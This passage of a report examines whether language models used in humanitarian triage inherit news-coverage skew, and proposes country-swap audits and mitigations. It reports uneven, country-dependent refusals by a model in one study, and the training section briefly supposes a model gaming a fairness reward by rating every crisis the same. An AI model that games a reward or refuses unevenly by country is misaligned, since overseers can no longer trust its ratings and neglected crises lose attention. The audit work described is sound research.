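The projects that rank or measure needs mostly use data other than news. HungerMap Live, which WFP launched in April 2026, covers more than 50 countries. DevelopmentAid's *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026) lists its inputs as the work of over 300 analysts, government-validated statistics, a standard hunger index, and agricultural and economic data. WFP can't reach all 6 million Somalis facing hunger, and *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (Steinberg,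 2026) reports that the platform helps the agency place supplies in particular areas before conditions get worse. Sparse news coverage of a Somali district shouldn't lower its priority on such a map, though sparse survey data might.

In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, Annan (2026), who leads research at the IRC, describes a pilot project in Somalia. The IRC plans to use satellite images to find children who don't appear in any census, so that health workers can vaccinate them. It hopes to find 10 to 20% more children this way. AI can therefore reduce a skew in who gets counted as well as pass one on.

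The IRC has also been cautious with its text projects. Before any client used the Signpost assistant, staff in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya spent six months scoring its draft answers for safety and suitability for distressed people. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because nearly a quarter of the answers still failed, a person reviewed every reply, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. The failures were in the quality of the answers, and Annan doesn't break them down by country or language.

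ReliefWeb, the UN's website for humanitarian reports, stopped a pilot in which a model extracted key figures from documents before it reached production. Staff changes were the immediate reason, but the work had also raised hard questions about consistency. If the model copies the number of people a plan targets instead of the number who need help, any later comparison that uses the figure will understate that crisis.

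Individual staff may give language models more influence over priorities than any official project does. In a 2025 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training organization, 93% of respondents used AI tools, and 70% of those who used AI at work used commercial ones such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. Only 22% said their organization had a formal AI policy. People who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do, so 93% is likely too high for aid workers in general. The academy's follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), had 1,729 responses and again found that individuals drove most of the adoption. Access Now's *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026) describes algorithmic systems entering the sector mostly "by the backdoor", often without safeguards.

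Nobody has counted how many of these people ask a chatbot to set priorities. An overworked programme officer could easily paste in ten field reports and ask which three to raise at the morning meeting. The agency would then have used a language model for triage without having decided to, and this use would not appear on any list of its AI projects.

### Whose reports chatbots cite

Chatbots that search the web can draw on sources other than the press, and at least for African crises they mostly do. Hezron Ochiel asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity about subjects such as conflict, hunger, displacement and water in ten African countries for *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (African Arguments, August 2026). Ochiel then sorted the 1,083 verifiable citations by the kind of organization behind them.

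UN agencies and other multilateral bodies supplied 68.8% of the citations, and organizations based in the country under discussion supplied 5.5%. Five producers, led by the UN children's agency, UNICEF, accounted for 40.3%. Source records were incomplete for some chatbots, so Ochiel also checked ChatGPT alone, which had complete records for all 90 questions. The shares for ChatGPT were similar, at 70.9% multilateral and 7.2% local.

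Kenya accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations. If Kenya had about a tenth of all the citations, the local share for the other nine countries was about 3%. None of the 100 citations on the Democratic Republic of the Congo came from a Congolese organization. Sudan also had no local citations, and Somalia had one. Ochiel asked every question in English, which would favour Kenyan sources over Congolese ones that publish in French. Many aid organizations also have regional offices in Nairobi. Answers that cited a local organization rarely cited only local sources. *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (2026), a follow-up using the same index, found that 28 of 33 such answers also cited a UN body.

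These results are mildly reassuring about coverage skew. News outlets supplied less than a third of the citations, even if every source that wasn't a multilateral agency is counted as news. A chatbot that draws on UN reports can give the right number of hungry people in Chad even if newspapers rarely write about the country. But its answers will then reflect the agencies' view of a crisis. The agencies are raising money for their own programmes, and they may know little about a town where they have no staff. People at a local clinic or radio station might know more, but the chatbot is unlikely to cite them.

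The count doesn't measure how important the chatbots consider any of these crises, because every question named the country or concerned one of the ten. Ochiel didn't test whether a chatbot would mention Chad when someone asks about the world's worst emergencies. We also can't tell from a list of citations which facts the model used or how much weight it gave them. The study had no comparison group outside Africa. If Ukrainian organizations supplied 30% of the citations on Ukraine, the 5.5% would look like a problem specific to Africa, whereas a similarly low share would suggest that chatbots prefer UN sources everywhere. Ochiel notes that the study also couldn't determine how many good local sources existed for each question.

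### A model that picks stories for a reporter

Newsrooms have begun to test language models on deciding what is news, a task close to the one that produced the skew. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) built a system to screen trade articles for a reporter who covers the use of AI in journalism. They prompted the model to find each example of a newsroom using AI and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5, considering timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal.

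The best of five OpenAI models, o3, found 72 of the 75 examples that the researchers had marked in 20 articles, and added seven wrong ones. The models were much worse at rating the examples. Their ratings exactly matched the average of three human raters 14 to 46% of the time, and came within one point 72 to 92% of the time. They tended to rate examples too high. Giving every example the same rating, the humans' overall average, would have produced smaller squared errors than any of the models did.

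The human raters barely agreed with one another either. Pairs of raters scored between 0.03 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can't match human judgment closely when the humans disagree this much, so some of its apparent errors are differences of opinion.

The researchers then ran the system on live news alerts for a week, and the reporter, who was one of them, rated a random 20 of the 274 examples it found. The model's average rating was 3.27 and the reporter's was 3.47, but their ratings of individual examples matched exactly only 27% of the time and came within a point only 47% of the time. Comparing only the averages would have missed this disagreement. The model caught half of the leads that the reporter rated 4 or higher. The system was still useful, because three of the leads that both rated highly were new to the reporter.

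The finding most relevant to crises is that the model undervalued practical effects compared with technical novelty and overrated vague ideas that sounded interesting. If a model screening foreign news did the same, it might rate a new type of drone attack above the fourth year of a famine, for much the same reasons that Galtung and Ruge gave for human editors. That is a guess, because the experiment covered a single specialist beat and never compared countries. The alerts also came from Google searches for chosen keywords, so the model could not rate stories that those searches missed.

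### From a skewed judgment to a missed delivery

A skew can affect people only if it changes a decision, and the steps differ between uses.

**An early-warning ranking.** Suppose an aid agency uses a language model to read local reports each week and score 200 districts for famine risk. Grain prices rise in one district, but it has no reporters, so nobody publishes the increase. The model treats the lack of reports as a sign of calm and ranks the district 60th. The agency sends food in advance only to the top 30, so when the hunger becomes obvious, the nearest supplies are weeks away. False alarms, like those from the forecasting models about neglected wars, can do as much harm if staff learn to ignore the district. A system like HungerMap Live avoids much of the problem of missing reports because it starts from food data, but insecurity can keep out survey teams as well as reporters.

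A donor may receive appeals in several languages and styles, have a model summarize them and label each by urgency, and have staff read only those near the top. The label may depend on the language, as the labels for one gas leak did, or on whether the appeal names a child or gives only totals. Applicants already use AI too. Sudan's volunteer networks, which have helped more than 11.5 million people since the war began in 2023, use it to meet donors' paperwork requirements, according to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). This should help small groups compete with large charities' professional writers. But if every appeal is equally polished, the country's name may influence the label more, because the rest of the text varies less between appeals.

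**Advice to a donor.** If a donor asks a chatbot without search where to give $1,000, it will probably suggest the crises most common in its training text. The donor picks one and never learns what the model left out. A human adviser who overlooked the same crises would affect a few dozen clients, but millions of people may use the same chatbot, and their mistakes would all lean in the same direction instead of cancelling out. A private donor may also decide in five minutes, while government officials have months and a set of severity figures for their annual budgets. With search, the chatbot might find a list of forgotten crises and direct people to neglected places instead.

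A skewed AI news summary could make later models more skewed if developers train on it. For example, a website might publish a daily AI summary that picks ten stories from a thousand and leaves out the only one about Chad. If developers later used the site's pages to train a new model, a slightly smaller share of its training text would be about Chad, and it would be slightly less likely to select stories about the country. If each round cut Chad's share of the text by 10%, five rounds would reduce it to 59% of the original. The real decline should be slower, because the original articles and UN reports usually stay online and developers can train on those too. The effect would become serious if summaries greatly outnumbered original reporting, or if newspapers blocked the crawlers that collect training text and the summary sites did not.

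### How a ten percent markdown decides who gets aid

Aid agencies now have to leave out many people who need help. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026), about 234 million people need emergency aid, but the UN's plan for 2027 covers only the 148 million in the direst need. For 2026, WFP planned to feed 110 million of the 318 million people facing crisis levels of hunger, according to allAfrica's *WFP to Prioritize Feeding 110 Million of the Hungriest in 2026* (2025). A small error in a score can decide whether a plan like these includes someone.

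In a hypothetical example, a fund has $40 million and six appeals, each of which needs $10 million to help 200,000 people. A language model scores the appeals for severity, and the fund pays for the four with the highest scores. The model lowers the scores of appeals from countries that get little news coverage by 10%.

| Appeal | News coverage | Correct score | Model's score | Funded on correct scores | Funded on model's scores |
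|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 92 | 82.8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | High | 85 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Low | 78 | 70.2 | Yes | Yes |
| D | Low | 74 | 66.6 | Yes | No |
| E | High | 70 | 70 | No | Yes |
| F | Low | 55 | 49.5 | No | No |

The model marks down four appeals, but only D loses funding as a result. A and C still get their money, and F wouldn't have got any under the correct scores. The 200,000 people in D lose all their help from the fund, which goes instead to 200,000 people in E whose situation is slightly less severe. Given the other scores, any little-covered appeal in D's place with a correct score between 70 and about 77.7 would lose its funding to E.

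The loss is small when counted across all the people helped, because the fund has replaced an appeal that deserved a score of 74 with one that deserved 70. The effect on fairness is larger, because a steady markdown always hurts the appeal from the little-covered country, while a random error of the same size would hurt D in some years and E in others.

The size of the harm also depends on how much money the fund has and how it divides it. With $50 million, it would pay for the same five appeals under either set of scores. If it kept $40 million but split it in proportion to the scores, D would get about $6.28 million instead of $6.52 million, a loss of 4%. Raising the scores of little-covered appeals by 10% would not change which four appeals get funded here, but with other numbers it could push out a more severe crisis that was in the news.

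An agency can't simply replace every cutoff with smaller shares for everyone. A World Food Programme evaluation found that ration cuts left assistance spread too thinly to work well.

### Which harms have people observed?

The best-documented harm is that headlines have changed how governments distribute emergency relief, which happened without AI. Both American data and officials' accounts support this. Researchers have also observed language models making errors that could do harm, including assigning urgency labels that vary with language and undervaluing practical effects when rating news.

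Nobody has yet documented a case in which a crisis lost aid because a language model inherited the skew in news coverage. The four paths above and the cutoff example are all inferences. The nearest field evidence comes from interviews in north-west Nigeria about AI in aid projects, reported in *Integration of AI tools into management and governance of humanitarian projects* (Unaam and Unaam, 2026). Interviewees raised concerns about shifts in attention and about national organizations losing influence, but they also described benefits such as greater transparency. HumAngle makes a stronger claim in *AI Cannot Protect What It Does Not Understand*, that AI trained on Western data struggles to interpret African conflicts. It argues for this claim without measuring harm, and it proposes a lab of its own as the remedy.

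The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the harm isn't happening. According to WFP's evaluation, the agency has limited data on inclusion and exclusion errors, meaning people who get aid they don't qualify for and people who qualify but get none. Without good counts of these errors, an agency can't tell whether a model added to them. If an aid worker moved a district down a priority list because of a private chat with ChatGPT, there would probably be no record of the chat's role, and people in that district would have no way to know that a model had been involved.

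## How to audit a model for this skew, and how to reduce it

An aid agency's own records may never show that a language model pushed a district down a list, but the agency can test the model before relying on it. A search in December 2026 found no study that compares models' severity ratings of real events with the news coverage of those events while holding severity constant. Nemkova measured coverage but asked models for forecasts, not ratings. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) had seven open models assess invented war crimes and other violations of international law, partly by rating their severity from 1 to 10, and then swapped the countries involved. They didn't measure coverage. An audit could combine Nemkova's measurement of coverage with the severity ratings used in *Poli-Bias*.

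### Swapping the country in a crisis report

1. Write 20 short reports of floods, epidemics, attacks and other emergencies that could plausibly happen in any of 40 countries. Use invented town names and future dates.
2. Copy each report for every country and for six death tolls from 10 to 3,000, changing nothing else. This makes 4,800 prompts.
3. Add controls: a few invented countries, and copies in which only the opening sentence has different wording.
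4. Ask for a severity rating from 0 to 10, with one report per conversation.
5. Record every refusal, and every answer that dismisses the report as false.

Using invented towns and future dates in the reports keeps the model from recognizing a real event and rating it from memory. Showing the model one report at a time hides the comparison, which matters because Lukk found larger gaps when prompts disguised it.

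Audits need these controls because models are inconsistent even when nothing important changes. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence, the answers differed substantially. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added 1.24 points to that difference on their 15-point scale of uneven treatment, compared with 0.57 points for swapping invented countries or real ones without recent conflicts.

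Refusals can hide much of the bias. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% of the pairs of countries in conflict or tension. In a triage system, such a refusal could be worse than a low rating, because the report might get no rating.

### From ratings to a ratio of deaths

The auditor then fits this equation to the ratings:

rating = a + b × ln(deaths) + c

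Here a is a constant, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is the slope, or how fast ratings rise with deaths. The country term, c, is how much higher or lower the model rates the same report when it names a particular country instead of the reference country, for which c is zero.

Suppose the reference is Italy, the constant is 1, the slope is 1 and another country's term is −0.4.

| Deaths | Rating in Italy | Rating in the other country |
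|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 149 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

The other country needs 149 deaths to get the rating that Italy gets for 100. In general, the equivalent death ratio is e^(−c/b), which here is e^0.4, or about 1.5. (With base-10 logarithms, the same two numbers would give 2.5, so auditors must say which they used.)

Small errors matter because they are in an exponent, as with the death ratios for television coverage. If the country term could be between −0.6 and −0.2, the ratio could be between 1.2 and 1.8. With a slope of only 0.2, the central estimate rises to 7.4 and the range is 2.7 to 20. Auditors should therefore publish the slope and the country term as well as the ratio.

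The slope may be shallow. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. When each sum came in a separate prompt, the ratings rose very little with the amount. The fitted exponents for nine models were between 0.01 and 0.37, where 1 would mean that doubling the sum doubles the rating. When two of the models rated all the sums together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. If models rate deaths the way they rate money, rating reports separately would produce a shallow slope and an alarming ratio, while rating them together would produce nearly proportional ratings that a logarithmic curve fits badly. The format could change the result this much, so the best one for an audit is the one the agency will use.

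The equation also assumes that the slope for deaths is the same in every country. If the slope were 1 in Italy but 0.8 in the other country, with no country term, it would take 316 deaths in the other country to match 100 in Italy, and about 5,600 to match 1,000. The auditor should check this assumption by fitting a separate slope for each country.

Finally, the auditor has to decide in advance what an unbiased result would be, as *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) does for each of its tests. For severity ratings, the estimated effect of the country should be zero when the report states all the relevant facts. When the report gives few details, a model might reasonably infer more lasting damage where hospitals are scarce, so the auditor should test both kinds of report. For questions about who should get aid, the baseline also depends on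 which standard of priority the agency accepts.

### Did the skew come from the news?

A nonzero country term doesn't show where the skew came from. To investigate that, the auditor can run a second regression with one row per country:

country term = constant + β₁ × coverage + β₂ × ln(income per head) + β₃ × need

If the model has simply inherited the skew in coverage, β₁ should be positive, meaning that heavily covered countries get higher ratings for the same facts even when income and need are equal. If it has learned to favour poor countries, β₂ should be negative. A positive β₃ that disappears when the reports state the facts would suggest that the model is sensibly inferring need. The analysis relies heavily on places such as Gaza, which is poor but heavily covered, to separate the effect of coverage from that of income.

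To measure coverage, an auditor could compare actual with predicted coverage, as Madureira and colleagues did, but predict it from deaths or people in need instead of landslides. *Transnational Natural Disaster Reporting*, the website for Fetzer and Garg's study, describes daily counts of country mentions that would suit this. The raw number of articles is worth testing too.

An auditor should choose a few explanatory variables beforehand. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* used 47 country characteristics to explain coverage. With that many, two or three would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

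News archives are only a proxy for training text, but for some models researchers can search the training text itself. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) studied OLMo, a family of models with a public pretraining collection called Dolma, and related the models' answers to how often names appeared in it. Researchers could count mentions of countries and crises in Dolma the same way, instead of relying on news archives. OLMo is weaker than the leading commercial models, so the result might not apply to them.

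Comparing a model before and after post-training helps locate the cause of a skew. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) makes this comparison with open models, swapping names in sentences whose wording already settles the correct label. Rich countries got more favourable labels than poor ones, most clearly for "humanitarian resilience". Post-training made the biases smaller but left their direction unchanged, which suggests they began in pretraining. (The paper gives the same pair of averages, 0.346 and 0.432, for the size of the bias and its variation between languages, so one pair may be a copying error.) As with ChatGPT's rankings of places, an unfavourable label could bring a country more aid or less.

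None of this yet fills the research gap on real events. To address it, an auditor could give a model the recorded facts of 300 past disasters and ask it to rate each one twice, once with the event's name, place and date and once without. Subtracting the second rating from the first shows how much those details change the rating. If this difference grows with the number of articles about the event, among disasters of the same type and similar severity, the model is treating famous events as worse than equally harmful obscure ones. Proving that coverage caused this would still require a later experiment that varies the training text.

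The list of disasters needs care because databases miss some. *The Course of News Events* (2026) compared landslides in the disaster database EM-DAT with those reported in German newspapers. Some landslides in EM-DAT apparently got no German coverage, and some in the papers seem to be missing from EM-DAT.

Heavy coverage may also have effects that a test of average ratings would miss. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) found that models handled questions about Israel and Palestine and about Russia and Ukraine least sensitively, and that their handling of Rwanda and the Great Lakes region was consistently among their best. Abboud and colleagues also found more uneven treatment of those two conflicts than of Ethiopia and Eritrea. A well-known conflict may trigger stronger associations, some raising a severity rating and others lowering it. An auditor should report the spread of ratings as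 well as their average.

### Repeating the test

A result from one English prompt is weak evidence of how a system will handle Amharic messages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found that urgency labels changed with the language, and Trhlik and colleagues found that preferences changed with the task. The audit should therefore run in every language the agency receives and in the exact format its software uses. The user's stated job may matter too. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, GPT-4o-mini failed 53% of the scenarios where users presented themselves as journalists, humanitarian workers or other professionals.

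Auditors also need to check a model's ratings against its behaviour, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models' preferences between outcomes didn't affect how well they worked. In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) tested for racial bias by having models act as editors and choose which missing-person cases to cover. For crises, an auditor could give the model 50 reports a day, ask it to choose five, rotate the country names among the reports, and count how often it leaves out each country.

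### Using an independent severity index

An agency can use a published index of crisis severity instead of relying on the model's judgment. According to *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (2025), the INFORM Severity Index combines the impact of a crisis, the conditions of the people affected and the complexity of the crisis. Human analysts update it monthly from public sources. The paper's formula for the index, impact times conditions plus complexity, can only be schematic, because three scores of 5 would give 30 and the published index has a maximum of 5.

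The index could be included in the prompt, or software could flag any crisis where the model's rating differs greatly from the index's. But the index is scored monthly, which is too slow for the first days after an earthquake, and it gives each crisis a single score, which can't be used to sort 200 messages from the same flood.

A harder problem is that indices and models can have the same blind spots. *Retrieving Floods without Floodlights* (2026) notes that EM-DAT overrepresents large, well-documented events and wealthier regions. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system built on ReliefWeb's reports may inherit their uneven geographic coverage. If neither reporters nor survey teams can reach a district, the model and the index may both rate it too low, so their agreement would not show that the ratings are accurate.

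### Hiding the country

Removing identifying details from a model's input can reduce the skew, because a model can't favour a country it can't identify. Nemkova's statistical forecaster received no country names, and its accuracy had almost no correlation with news coverage (−0.02). In the Boston triage audit, removing names, ages and genders nearly eliminated changes in the patients' ratings.

Telling a model to ignore the country is much less reliable than removing it from the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this for race and gender with 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured, in logits, how far each answer was from the one the model gave when the prompt left out race and gender. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of a "yes"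 by about 2.7.

| What the prompt did | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told the model not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told it to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Added a censored version and told it to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Some narrowed the gaps between groups, but they also shifted the answers in other ways, often towards "yes". Sending the censored text to a fresh copy of the model removes the influence completely, because that copy never receives the information. Instructions may work just as poorly against bias about countries. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini took the same side every time on historical events involving the UK and China,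 whether or not it was told to avoid bias.

Reports are harder to anonymize than loan applications, because a model can recognize Ethiopia from a mention of Tigray, the birr or a regional health bureau. More importantly, hiding the country removes useful information. A cholera outbreak with 500 cases is more dangerous where clinics have no supplies, and a reader who doesn't know the country can't take that into account. Hiding the country could therefore lead a system to underrate crises in the places it was meant to protect.

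An agency could replace a country's name with the facts that matter, such as the number of working hospitals, road access and the aid already on its way. Enough of these facts would identify the country again, but the model would at least have the relevant information. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, from the University of Zurich, recommends running the same question with and without a text's source. The agency could do the same with the country's name, and a person would review any report whose two ratings differed widely.

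### Finding local sources

Search can supply facts that a model never learned, but it doesn't automatically find local sources. Chatbots rarely cited local organizations when answering about African crises. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models in the region use less local and less diverse news than search engines do. Developers could have the model search in the languages of the affected area, or give it a list of local clinics, radio stations and aid groups to check first.

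Someone has to choose that list, and in some countries the easiest local source to find is the government. Adding evidence doesn't always help either, as the forecasting test with conflict counts showed. It can also be hard to notice how few facts a fluent answer contains. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared human and machine-written situation reports on disasters. For Cyclone Idai, one judge model rated the best machine reports as complete as the human benchmark. Yet across three disasters, machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0% of the official figures from the same day. An agency should check whether the answer includes the death toll and the number of people in need, not just a section for them.

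### Changing how developers test and train models

Nemkova proposes that developers report test results separately for countries with low, medium and high news coverage, because an overall score can hide a serious failure. If 90% of the test questions concern well-covered countries and a model gets 95% of those right but only 45% of the rest, its overall score is still 90%. Reporting by group takes little work, but it only reveals the problem and doesn't fix it. Scores for small groups are also unreliable, as with Nemkova's high-coverage group.

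The same study recommends annotating more data on neglected wars and having developers state what fraction of their training text discusses each conflict. These figures would make the inheritance test far easier, but companies that keep their training text secret have little reason to publish them.

More text on a neglected crisis should improve a model's factual knowledge of it, if such text exists. Repeating the same 22 articles on Chad adds no facts, and government propaganda could add false ones. Developers could instead train a model on pairs of crises that differ only in country and reward it for giving both the same rating. That directly targets the effect of country on ratings, but a model could also earn the reward by rating everything 5, so the training would also have to reward higher ratings for higher death tolls.

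### Human review

Cafferata and colleagues point out that experts can dismiss a wrongly marked place name when they see it, but may never notice one that the system missed. Reviewers may also overlook a report that a model marked too low. Arslan's reordered review queue shows that which cases reviewers check can matter as much as how many they check.

Even with a well-chosen sample, reviewers find errors slowly. If a model wrongly marks 2% of its low-rated reports, a reviewer who checks 50 of them at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. Showing that the mistakes mostly involve one country would take months of such samples. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* links its results to the supporting text, and similar links would let each reviewer check more cases.

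Human reviewers can share the model's skew because they follow the news too. An aid official who has seen Ukraine on television every night may see nothing wrong with a low rating for Chad. There may also be too few people to review everything. *AllotNet* (2026) argues that at current aid budgets, priorities cannot be set manually at scale. It proposes that people make the moral judgment and software apply it, using a rule that draws on many cultures and is simple enough to read. So far it has tested its model only on a simulated population whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

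### What developers' rules say

Developers' published rules support impartiality in general terms but give little guidance on ranking crises. The closest rule is in *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss model. It lists as violations partisan stances in global conflicts and content that opposes legitimate humanitarian aid, for example by denying the urgency of disaster relief. A model would break this rule if it called famine relief in Chad pointless, but probably not if it acknowledged the famine and ranked it tenth, behind several less severe crises.

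Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should treat people in similar situations the same way, and details such as nationality normally shouldn't change the quality of an answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes equal and fair treatment of all individuals among many values to weigh. Both would count against rating the same flood lower because it happened in a different country, but they don't settle whether a poorer victim has a stronger claim to aid.

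Both companies have also published tests of political even-handedness, which Abboud and colleagues describe as applying comparable standards across competing viewpoints. A model could pass those tests and still leave out a crisis that nobody argues about. A more useful rule for this problem would require a model to give the same facts the same severity rating in any country, and to state how it measures "worst" when it lists the world's worst crises. Auditors could test the first requirement with the country term and the second by reading the answers.
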